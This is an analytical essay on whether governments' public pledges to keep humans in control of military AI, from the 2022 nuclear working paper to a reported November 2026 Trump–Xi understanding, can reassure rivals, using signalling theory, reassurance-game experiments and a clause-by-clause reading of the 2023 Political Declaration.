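# Declared restraint on military AI as a signal of benign intent

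## What states have promised and why a promise might reassure

Since 2022, a growing number of governments have publicly promised to limit how their armed forces use artificial intelligence. Most of the promises concern human control, particularly over nuclear weapons, and none is a treaty. Declared restraint is a government's public statement that it will limit some military use of a technology. Such statements may serve several purposes, the most ambitious of which is to persuade a rival that the state does not intend to attack it.

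The most recent promise dates from November 2026. On the 20th, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who had met in Shenzhen the day before, had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 20 November 2026). CNBC had asked how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the technology race. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) recounts that he treated these as two separate matters and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." He thought American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models that he called dangerous. Earlier that week, the US government had tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced chips under a rule that Bessent's department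 had written with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

An official in Beijing would find it hard to judge Washington's intentions from the promise. Strictly speaking, the two halves of the interview are compatible, since a country can want the best AI in the world and also want a person to give the order for an attack. But Beijing learns from them that Washington intends to have better means than anyone else of doing what it promises not to do. An American official has much the same difficulty with China. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi urged Trump to help "ensure that AI remains under human control", a phrase that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reproduces. A government could easily say this whether it wanted peace or was waiting for the right time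 to act.

### The security dilemma and reassurance

Such a promise would have to solve the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety frighten another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. The political scientist John Herz gave the problem this name in 1950. Suppose a state buys an air-defence battery to shoot down bombers and places it near a border. The neighbour notices that the same missiles could also protect an army advancing some way past the frontier, and that its own aircraft could no longer stop that army. So it buys longer-range missiles, the first state responds by buying more batteries, and the cycle continues. This can happen even if neither government ever wants a war, because each can see what the other has bought but can only guess why.

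A US government fact sheet from November 2023 said that AI could help commanders avoid unintended escalation by giving them better information faster. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) quotes the passage. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration, and Chris Jenks is a law professor who advises the US Army's senior lawyer. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, said that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and gain an advantage by acting before its adversaries do. Both describe using AI to make decisions faster, but the fact sheet presents this as a way to make war less likely, while Liao presents it as a way to win one. A Chinese analyst could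 easily reverse the two descriptions, saying that China's use of AI reduces the risk of war and that the US uses it to gain an advantage.

Reassurance is an attempt to stop this spiral by persuading a rival that it will not be attacked or exploited if it holds back. For example, an army needs pontoon bridges near a river if it plans to cross, but has little use for them there if it only expects to defend. It can try to reassure its neighbour by moving the bridges a hundred kilometres to the rear, where the neighbour's satellites can find them. The aim is to persuade the neighbour not to call up more troops.

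That decision is hard because the neighbour does not know whether it faces a benign state, which prefers mutual restraint, or a hostile one, which would exploit a rival's restraint. If a country sends its reservists home, a benign neighbour would do the same, but a hostile one would march on the weakened frontier. Until then, the two may have identical barracks and make identical speeches. Real governments seldom fit either type exactly, and they change with elections, purges and scares, but the two types are enough to state the problem. A promise reassures a rival to the extent that it makes the rival think the state is more likely to be benign. Misjudging a neighbour is harmful in both directions, though not equally so. A state may lose territory if it trusts a hostile neighbour, or pay for an arms race that neither side wanted if it distrusts a benign one.

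A promise is weaker reassurance than moving a bridge, but it might still work for two reasons. It defines in advance an act that everyone will recognise as a breach, so a rival knows what to watch for and can take some comfort while the act does not occur. It also instructs the promising state's own officials. States that endorse the American declaration of 2023, for example, undertake to implement its measures when they develop or use military AI, and to release appropriate information about how they do so. Both reasons depend heavily on the wording, and the Shenzhen understanding has so little that a rival would have to guess what counts as a breach. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks contained it. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that when NBC asked Trump what minimum limits on AI he and Xi had in mind, he replied that they had not discussed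 definitions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained in public how the arrangement would operate, who would monitor it, or which operations count as "major".

### Dual-use technology and military integration

AI adds a further complication because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The pontoon bridge, by contrast, belongs to the army and has one evident job. Lorries are also dual-use. An army needs thousands of them to supply an advance, and a supermarket chain needs them to fill its shelves. If a government took its lorries off the army's books, they would still be on the country's roads.

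Much of the AI that armed forces use resembles civilian technology more than weaponry. Steene and Jenks explain that the "military AI capabilities" of the 2023 declaration include weapons, but also systems for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion, and others that combine intelligence data from many sensors. Any large company runs similar administrative software. Even a program that sorts satellite images for an army may differ from an insurer's mainly in which images it receives and who acts on the results.

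For this reason, it helps to distinguish possessing AI from military integration, which means building AI into weapons, command systems, training and doctrine (the rules by which an army plans to fight). A country may have superb AI laboratories while its general staff still works from paper maps. The reverse also occurs, when an army rebuilds its procedures around modest software.

The promises of recent years cover how states integrate AI, not what AI they possess. Bessent could say in one interview that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead, because the agreement is about who gives the order and the competition is about who has the best models. This is a coherent description of American policy, but it has an obvious weakness as reassurance, since a worried rival will consider the two together and ask how long it would take to turn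 the models into weapons if the policy changed.

### The pledges, 2022 to 2026

The statements that matter most for the question are these.

- July 2022: France, the United Kingdom and the United States promise, in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2023: the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague, ends with a joint call to action.
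- 16 February 2023: the United States presents the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at that summit, and revises it in November.
- September 2024: the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, produces a "Blueprint for Action".
- 16 November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (the Lima statement).
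- Late 2025: the United Nations General Assembly passes resolution 80/23, on military AI.
- 2026: the third REAIM summit meets in A Coruña, Spain.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi agree, on the American account, that humans will take part in military decisions that involve AI (the Shenzhen understanding).

These are different kinds of act. The nuclear working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), is a statement by three allies, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, about their own arsenals. Any state can endorse the Political Declaration, which adds no obligation under international law. A vote for a General Assembly resolution is hardly a promise in the ordinary sense, because a delegation votes on what states in general ought to do and may or may not have its own army in mind.

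The United States and China dealt with each other directly only at Lima and Shenzhen, and the two cases differ. After Lima, the White House published the sentence on human control, and China's own written summary of the meeting repeated the position, as the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reported in *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*. After Shenzhen, Bessent gave an account on television, and Xinhua used a more general phrase about human control of AI. If declared restraint requires a public statement by the government that restrains itself, the United States made one in November 2026, but it is less clear whether China did.

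### What a pledge might be meant to tell

A government that promises to keep humans in charge may be signaling peaceful aims, as assumed so far. It may instead want to show that it knows how to avoid accidents, or that it belongs to a coalition of states with shared standards. Governments seldom say which of these they mean, and they often mean more than one.

A promise to restrain military AI would suggest peaceful aims if an aggressor needed AI for, say, an opening attack too fast for any staff officer to approve. A state that renounced such attacks would be giving up something an aggressor wants, and its rival would have some reason to relax. The promise is reassuring only if an aggressor needs AI, because a hostile government that is content to have a general order an invasion loses nothing by promising to leave that decision to a general.

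Official statements are more often about accidents. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the new US–China dialogue on AI was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September the two governments had already agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and on an understanding about crisis communications between their militaries. At the end of the same visit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American technology to China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). These positions are consistent, because two countries that expect to remain rivals still have good reason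 to avoid a war by mistake.

Care about accidents is poor evidence of peaceful aims. A government planning a conquest also wants its drones to hit their intended targets, and does not want a computer fault to start the war before it is ready. A convincing pledge of human control may even make a malfunction look deliberate. If Washington persuades Beijing that a person controls every major American operation, Beijing has less reason to treat a strange and alarming incident as a malfunction. An incident channel can help by letting the side whose system failed say so quickly, but only if the other side believes it.

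The coalition message is plainest with the Political Declaration. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states. Later that month the US Defense Department article *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number at 47 and described the US government as leading the effort to build norms for military AI. The U.S. State Department (2023) thanked a long list of countries for a step towards a "collective vision". By the endorsers' first meeting, in March 2024, there were 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China and Russia were absent from the early list. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that they may have objected more to who wrote the text than to its substance. That guess is reasonable,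 and if it is right, the declaration did little to reassure the two states whose fears matter most to Washington.

BASIC (2025), a British think tank, examined how NPT members speak about their nuclear duties and found that they frequently claim responsibility to justify their own practices while criticising those of others. The nuclear pledges on AI began in a similar way. In June 2022, the British government promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons and encouraged other nuclear states to do the same (Arms Control Association, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*). The joint paper with France and the United States followed within weeks. A reader in Moscow or Beijing could take this as an invitation to join them or as three allies setting a standard by which to fault their rivals, and both readings may be correct.

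The main question about declared restraint is whether it can show peaceful aims, because a state that holds back needs to know above all whether its rival will exploit the opening. Avoiding accidents and belonging to a coalition are worthwhile in themselves, but they make peaceful aims harder to infer, because a rival can attribute a pledge to the promiser's fear of malfunctions or its wish to lead a group of like-minded states. And if a hostile state could have made the same statement just as easily, the statement is what theorists call cheap talk, as opposed to a costly signal, which a hostile state would lose too much by copying. Bessent's remarks before the Shenzhen meeting suggest a fear of accidents, and a government with aggressive plans could easily have said everything in his account of the agreement itself.

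## When a promise changes a rival's belief

A rival can learn a little from any statement that a peaceful government is somewhat more likely to make than an aggressive one, even a promise as easy to make as the Shenzhen one. Economists and political scientists use a signalling model to work out how much.

The model has a sender, which knows whether it is benign or hostile, and a receiver, which does not. The receiver starts with a prior belief about how likely the sender is to be benign, which it might base on past wars, speeches or intercepted cables. The sender then does something visible, such as making a pledge or declining to. The receiver revises its belief and decides whether to hold back or build up its own forces.

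The revision follows Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability. Write p for the prior belief, b for the share of benign states that would make the pledge, and h for the share of hostile states that would make it. After seeing the pledge, the receiver should think the sender benign with probability

pb / (pb + (1 − p)h).

The numerator represents the benign states that pledge, and the denominator represents all the states that pledge. If b and h are equal, the formula gives back p, so the receiver learns nothing from the pledge, however formal it is.

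### A worked example

The payoffs in this example are hypothetical. The receiver gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it builds while the sender holds back, 0 if both build, and −4 if it holds back while the sender builds. A benign sender will hold back and a hostile one will build. If the receiver thinks the sender is benign with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, from holding back and 3p from building. The two are equal when p is 0.8.

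This receiver prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, even an unopposed lead, but it will build unless it is at least 80 per cent sure the other side is benign. This is because it gains one point (4 instead of 3) by trusting a benign state and loses four by trusting a hostile one.

Suppose the receiver's prior belief that its rival is benign is 0.5, as if the rival were drawn at random from 100 benign governments and 100 hostile ones. If 95 of the benign governments and 85 of the hostile ones would sign a vague communiqué, then 95 of the 180 signers are benign. A signature therefore raises the receiver's belief only to 0.53, and it goes on building. A more demanding pledge might be to scrap a weapon that an attacker would miss far more than a defender. Perhaps 90 of the benign governments would make that pledge, and 20 of the hostile ones. Now 90 of the 110 governments that pledge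 are benign, so the receiver's belief rises to 0.82 and it holds back. The decision is close, because holding back is worth 2.55 points and building is worth 2.45.

| | Vague communiqué | Demanding pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Benign states that agree | 95% | 90% |
| Hostile states that agree | 85% | 20% |
| Belief after agreement | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Belief after refusal | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The receiver learns much more from a refusal to sign the communiqué than from a signature, because it expects governments to sign. Only 20 of the 200 governments refuse, and 15 of those are hostile, so a refusal lowers the receiver's belief that a government is benign from 0.5 to 0.25.

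The effect on decisions is just as lopsided. A signature on the communiqué persuades the receiver to hold back only if its prior belief was between about 0.78 and 0.80, while a refusal persuades it to start building if its prior belief was anywhere between 0.80 and about 0.92. A government might reasonably sign such a text solely to avoid the suspicion that refusing would cause.

A refusal is this damaging only when benign states almost never refuse, and even a benign Chinese or Russian government might refuse a text from the United States, such as the Political Declaration. If 30 of the benign governments and 40 of the hostile ones refused such a text, a refusal would lower the receiver's belief that a government is benign only from 0.5 to 0.43.

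### When talk is enough

The percentages in the example were assumptions, but a theory of signalling has to derive them from what each type of government wants. The simplest case is cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a better-informed sender passes a message to a receiver, whose action determines how well both do. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible facts into segments and in effect reports only which segment contains the truth.

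Suppose a front-line commander needs between 0 and 100 extra companies, with every number equally likely. Headquarters wants to send exactly what he needs, but he always wants ten more. Exact requests will not work, because he would add ten to the true figure, headquarters would subtract ten, and he would then add twenty. A rough request can work if he says "a few" when he needs fewer than 30 and "a lot" when he needs more, and headquarters sends the middle of the range, 15 or 65. A commander who needs 20 would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he honestly asks for a few. One who needs 50 would like 60, so he honestly asks for a lot. If the commander always wanted 25 or more above his real need, no dividing line would make him answer honestly, and headquarters should ignore his request.

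How much talk can convey therefore depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if their interests are identical, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything it knows, but if their interests are exactly opposed, the receiver learns nothing from the message. The notes credit the economist Thomas Schelling with noticing this contrast in 1960.

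Cheap talk works poorly for reassurance. A benign state wants its rival to hold back so that both can save money, and a hostile state wants its rival to hold back so that it can attack. If saying "we are peaceful" had any effect, both kinds of state would say it. Assuming that states can only talk makes it easy to reach pessimistic conclusions about the security dilemma. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) points to this assumption in a 2013 model that Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay offered in support of the pessimistic view.

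Rivals can still believe each other on matters where they share an interest. A government about to test a missile may warn its neighbour first. A hostile government would do the same, because it does not want the test to start a war at a time it did not choose. The neighbour can therefore believe the warning, but it learns nothing from it about whether the government is hostile. The US–China channel for AI incidents could be useful in the same way.

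A promise can also become more credible when other people act on it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes firms that make costly adjustments because they expect leaders to cooperate. If a government announces that it will open a border, for example, its exporters may build warehouses beside the crossing. A leader who secretly meant to keep the border closed would be ruining his own exporters, so if he is unwilling to do that, the announcement alone shows that he is sincere. A pledge about military software has no obvious equivalent of the warehouses, unless companies turn down defence work because of it.

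Most official promises probably carry some penalty for breaking them, but not a ruinous one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, the receiver can verify everything, so the sender may keep silent but cannot lie. A president who breaks a public promise usually suffers embarrassment or loses votes. A rival has to judge whether that would matter to a government planning a war.

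### Kydd's reassurance game

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other through actions rather than talk if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the idea in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), where he used it to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's military cuts persuaded wary Western observers in the late 1980s.

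In Yoder and Haynes's version of the game, each of two states knows its own type and has to guess the other's. Each can cooperate, which here means holding back, or defect. The payoffs to a state are as follows:

| | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

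Benign and hostile states lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but only hostile states prefer exploiting a rival to cooperating with it. A benign state therefore always has slightly more reason to risk being exploited, and reassurance depends on that difference.

The states play twice. In the first round, the payoffs are multiplied by a number α, which sets how much is at stake compared with the second round. Both states move at the same time, see what the other did, revise their beliefs and play again for the full payoffs.

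A hostile state has reason to cooperate in the first round when the stakes are low, because it can win trust to exploit later. When the stakes are high and trust is low, even a benign state is afraid to cooperate. Kydd showed that there is always a range of stakes between these extremes at which benign states cooperate and hostile ones do not, so a state's first move reveals which kind it is.

The range follows from the payoffs. Let t be each state's estimate of the probability that the other is benign, and suppose that benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not. A hostile state that defects at once expects 2αt in the first round and nothing in the second, because it has revealed that it is hostile. If it pretends to be benign, it gets α from a benign partner in the first round and 2 from exploiting that partner in the second, but it loses α to a hostile partner. Its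 expected payoff is then t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α. A hostile state therefore gains nothing by pretending as long as α is at least 2t.

A benign state expects a payoff of t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α if it cooperates and tα if it defects. Cooperating is at least as good when α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.

At a trust level of one third, the first-round stakes have to be between 0.67 and 2 times the second-round stakes, which is a generous range. At a trust level of one tenth, they have to be between 0.20 and 0.25 times the second-round stakes. Kydd's claim that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" is fair, but very mistrustful governments have to find a first step of almost exactly the right size, and no ministry can measure the stakes of a military concession to within a few per cent.

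The practical advice is to start small. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) reaches a similar result for groups of many players, who can build trust through small cooperative gestures. But the gesture still has to be large enough to hurt a hostile state. Signing a communiqué puts almost nothing at stake, and when stakes are that low in the game, hostile states also cooperate at least some of the time.

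Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. In each game a computer paired the players, assigned each a benign or hostile type, and showed them the chance that a partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. After the first round the players guessed each other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and then played again for up to a dollar.

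Kydd's mechanism appeared in the results. Benign players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in the first round at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, so cooperation was better evidence of benign intent when the stakes were higher. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the theory predicts.

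They did so much less often than the theory predicts, however. At the best level of stakes, just over 40 per cent of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. Even when players knew that a partner was probably benign, the figure never rose above 54 per cent. Where benign players should have cooperated in the first round, given how others actually played, they defected 43.4 per cent of the time and lost money as a result. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting.

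Many of these defectors also inferred too little from their partners' choices. When a partner cooperated, their trust rose by 0.19, compared with 0.25 among players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Diplomats may well be better at this than students, as Yoder and Haynes allow. But the students knew the exact odds and payoffs and had no history with each other, which should have made the problem easier for them than it is for a government.

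### Four ways to pay for a promise

Kydd's states gain credibility by giving up a chance to exploit someone. Other signals involve a loss of money or reputation, and it matters when the sender bears that loss and whether it can avoid it. Fearon (1997) distinguished two methods of signalling in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A leader ties his hands when he arranges to suffer later if he breaks his word, typically because voters would punish him. He sinks costs when he spends money he cannot recover at the outset, for example by mobilising troops.

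Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these methods differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on the sender's later actions. Sunk costs fall immediately, whatever happens next, while tied-hands costs fall later and only if the sender breaks its word. The other two combinations are instalment costs, which fall later whatever the sender does, and reducible costs, which fall immediately but which the sender can recover by keeping its word. Quek wrote mostly about threats but defines all four broadly enough to cover promises.

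| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost? | A possible example for a promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Demolishing obsolete tanks in an expensive public ceremony |
| Instalment | Over time | No | Funding a joint monitoring centre for twenty years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, by keeping the promise | Staking a leader's re-election on the promise |
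| Reducible | At once | Yes, by keeping the promise | Converting a shell factory to make tractors, which pays off only if it goes on making them |

Few real signals belong to only one type. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands, because the government pays for it whether or not war comes and is more likely to win if it does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. Building special facilities for nuclear weapons at existing allied airbases cost $384 million in all, which is a sunk cost. He estimates that maintaining a single base costs about $260 million a year, which is an instalment cost. An observer has to discount the instalments because they lie in the future and a later government may stop paying them.

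Whether a sacrifice reassures a rival depends less on its size than on whether a hostile state would find it harder to make than a benign one would. In the payoffs above, a benign state gains 2 when its rival trusts it, because both then cooperate instead of both defecting. A hostile state also gains 2, because it can exploit the rival. Burning money therefore would not prove a government's good intentions, since a hostile government would be willing to burn just as much. With threats, however, spending money is evidence of resolve, because a state that badly wants a piece of territory will spend more than one that does not.

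Penalties that depend on later behaviour are more useful for reassurance, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a hostile state would lose 1.5 points by breaking a promise. Exploiting a trusting rival would then bring it only 0.5 points, less than the 1 it gets from mutual cooperation, so it would make the promise and keep it. Its rival could safely hold back but would be just as unsure of the state's aims as before. If the penalty were only 0.5, the hostile state would make the promise and break it. Because a hostile state would make the promise in either case, the promise isn't evidence of peaceful aims, even when the penalty makes it safe to rely on. It stays safe only as long as the penalty lasts.

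Quek then tested how people judge the four kinds of cost. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

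| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost raised the rating only when it was reducible, meaning that X could recover it. With low sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, the rating fell slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, since the sender could have done more and chose not to. High costs clearly raised the rating when they were sunk or reducible, and raised it more modestly for tied hands. For instalment costs, the difference between no cost and a high cost was not statistically significant. The manuscript concludes that only reducible costs work at low levels, but the printed version, *Four Costly Signaling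 Mechanisms* (Quek 2021), claims more cautiously that reducible costs can do so.

Participants in the experiment judged a country's resolve, meaning whether it would fight, and not whether a country that promised restraint could be hostile in disguise. People may judge a promise not to attack quite differently from a threat to attack, so the experiment doesn't establish that governments should attach refundable deposits to their AI pledges, though perhaps they should. When Yoder and Haynes wrote, they could name only two other experiments on reassurance, one of them by Quek.

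### Whether a rival can ever know

Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, reject most of this. They hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so have to compete for power. According to E-International Relations' *Can the Security Dilemma Ever be Escaped?*, Mearsheimer argues that a state's intentions could change at any time, even if its rivals knew them perfectly today. Because its survival is at stake, a state would need to be certain of others' intentions to trust them, and since it can't be, it has to treat them as threats. He also thinks it is impossible to distinguish offensive military capability from defensive.

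The point about change is strong. In the worked example, the demanding pledge raised the receiver's belief to 0.82, just above the 0.80 it needed. If the receiver thinks there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that a benign government will have turned hostile by the time it matters, the pledge is no longer enough. A figure that low would be hard to defend for any great power over ten years. A receiver that had much better evidence at the start, and so a belief of 0.95, could tolerate a chance of about 16 per cent. The possibility of change therefore raises the standard of evidence considerably, but it does not make evidence useless. A change of intent is also less dangerous if the conversion time is long, meaning the time between deciding to abandon a pledge and fielding the capability that was given up.

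Mearsheimer's demand for certainty is easier to resist. Charles Glaser, another realist, and Kydd both argue that refusing to cooperate is also risky, because it can start an arms race with a state that was willing to hold back. A government has to compare that risk with the risk of cooperating, and a signal can change which looks greater even if it leaves plenty of doubt. In the example, at a belief of 0.95, holding back is worth 3.6 to the receiver and building is worth 2.85, so a receiver that insisted on assuming the worst would lose 0.75 points.

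Part of the disagreement is about how bad it would be to trust the wrong state. If the receiver would lose L points by holding back alone, and the other payoffs stay the same, it needs a belief of at least L/(L + 1) that the sender is benign before it holds back. A loss of 4 requires a belief of 0.80. A loss of 99, which might represent conquest, requires 0.99, far more than any pledge in the example produces. Offensive realists tend to write as though every act of restraint risked conquest. Holding back on a single military use of AI would usually risk much less, though a general staff and a foreign ministry may disagree about how much.

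Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism does not explain how rational states behave, because a rational state cannot ignore information. But they think it may describe how some people behave. Many of their students assumed the worst, and Yoder and Haynes saw the same tendency in the first Trump administration, which was highly confident that China was hostile even though experts disagreed. If they are right, an American or Chinese pledge could be good evidence of benign intent and still fail to persuade the government it was meant for.

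A separate objection is that the actions that would convince a rival, such as scrapping missiles or pulling back divisions, also leave a state easier to attack, so a benign state may not dare to take them. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, hostile states buy defensive weapons too, so a benign state has to make very large concessions to stand out. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

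Kydd would reply that a state can start with a smaller concession and work upwards. His game supports this, since some range of stakes always works, but that range is narrowest when trust is lowest, and those are the states Montgomery worries about. The students at Purdue also had trouble cooperating when trust was low. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at medium stakes.

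Promises about human control of military AI have mostly avoided Montgomery's problem because they require very little. A government that agrees to have a person approve each major operation gives up hardly any ability to defend itself, so benign states and most hostile ones can make the promise without fear.

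## What the 2023 declaration and the REAIM documents restrict

The American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is the most detailed of the recent promises. The revised version of November 2023 contains ten measures, lettered A to J, none of which rules out a weapon, a target or a type of operation. Most concern how carefully a military builds and uses its AI. How much they reassure other states depends on what a state would give up by following them, and on whether an aggressor would give up more than a peaceful state would.

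### What each clause costs

Clause A commits armed forces to the declaration's principles, so it restricts them only as much as the other nine clauses do. Under clause B, states should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that their forces use AI lawfully, which rules out only what the law already forbids. The same clause encourages states to consider using AI to protect civilians better, so if anything it promotes more military use of AI.

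Clause C requires senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications". This takes time, because a weapon has to wait for their approval. Steene and Jenks point out that the clause does not cover use, so a minister who has approved a targeting system need not approve its targets. Clause E does cover use. It says that personnel should exercise "appropriate care", which each state defines for itself.

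Clauses D and G cover measures that an army planning an invasion would also want. Clause D is about reducing unintended bias in software. Steene and Jenks explain that the word "unintended" is there because an army may want some bias, for example in a promotion system that favours air-defence officers when the army is short of them. Under clause G, states should train the people who use or approve AI, partly so that they don't trust it too readily.

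Clause F requires that a state's own defence personnel be able to audit how its systems work, which means contractors lose some secrecy. According to Steene and Jenks, the clause does not extend to anyone outside that state's defence establishment, so a rival learns nothing from it.

The last three clauses come closest to restricting something. Under clause H, each system should have an explicit, well-defined use. Read strictly, this would stop an army from issuing a general-purpose language model to every headquarters and letting officers find their own uses for it, although a government could define the use as "staff work". Under clause I, states should test systems rigorously throughout their lives. Under clause J, they should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. A state that took clause J seriously might decide not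 to build drones that keep hunting for targets after enemy jamming has cut their radio link, because nobody could call them back. But shutdown is only an example in the text, and a timer that ends each flight after twenty minutes might also count as a safeguard.

Testing, training and senior review all slow an army down, which may matter more to a hostile state than to a benign one. A government that plans to attack next spring cannot easily wait two years for a test programme. Complying with the declaration could therefore be weak evidence of benign intent. Signing it is much weaker evidence, because each state judges how much testing is enough and its rivals cannot see whether it has skipped any.

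The United States gave up the least, because it had adopted most of the measures before it proposed them. The US Defense Department issued five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and Steene and Jenks trace clause D to one of them. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes the declaration as an international version of Pentagon and NATO texts. An official in Beijing could learn from the declaration how the Pentagon already claimed to work, but could not conclude from it that the Pentagon would change its practices.

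### The sentence that disappeared

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces all twelve points of the original February 2023 text. One said that states should keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the only point that named a specific decision for humans to control, and a VOA editorial presenting the US government's case for the declaration mentioned it. The revised text, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates to 9 November, omits this point.

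Several other passages also became looser.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | Humans keep control and stay involved | No mention |
| Care by personnel | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Lawful use | "Effective steps" so that forces use AI only lawfully | "Appropriate steps" so that forces use AI lawfully |
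| Senior oversight | All high-consequence systems | High-consequence systems |
| Shutdown | Systems must have the ability to disengage or deactivate | Shutdown is one example of a safeguard |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |

The opening paragraph also became less demanding. In the version that the U.S. Department of State (2023) published in February, states should apply the measures "across the life cycle" of a system, but in the November version they should do so "at relevant stages." Some additions made the declaration more demanding, including the passage on protecting civilians and the warning about trusting machines too readily.

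Steene and Jenks go through the revised text clause by clause without mentioning the nuclear sentence, so the reason for its removal is unclear. The US government may have wanted more signatures. The American Society of International Law's note, published on 30 October 2023, said that no endorsers had been announced in the eight months since the launch. Two days later there were 32, and they had presumably seen the new wording. A looser text is easier to sign, but this explains the other changes better than the nuclear one, because most of the endorsers have no nuclear weapons and would have given up nothing. Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022. American officials may have preferred to pursue the matter separately with nuclear states.

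### The Pentagon directive behind the declaration

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" came from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the first version in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, that version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

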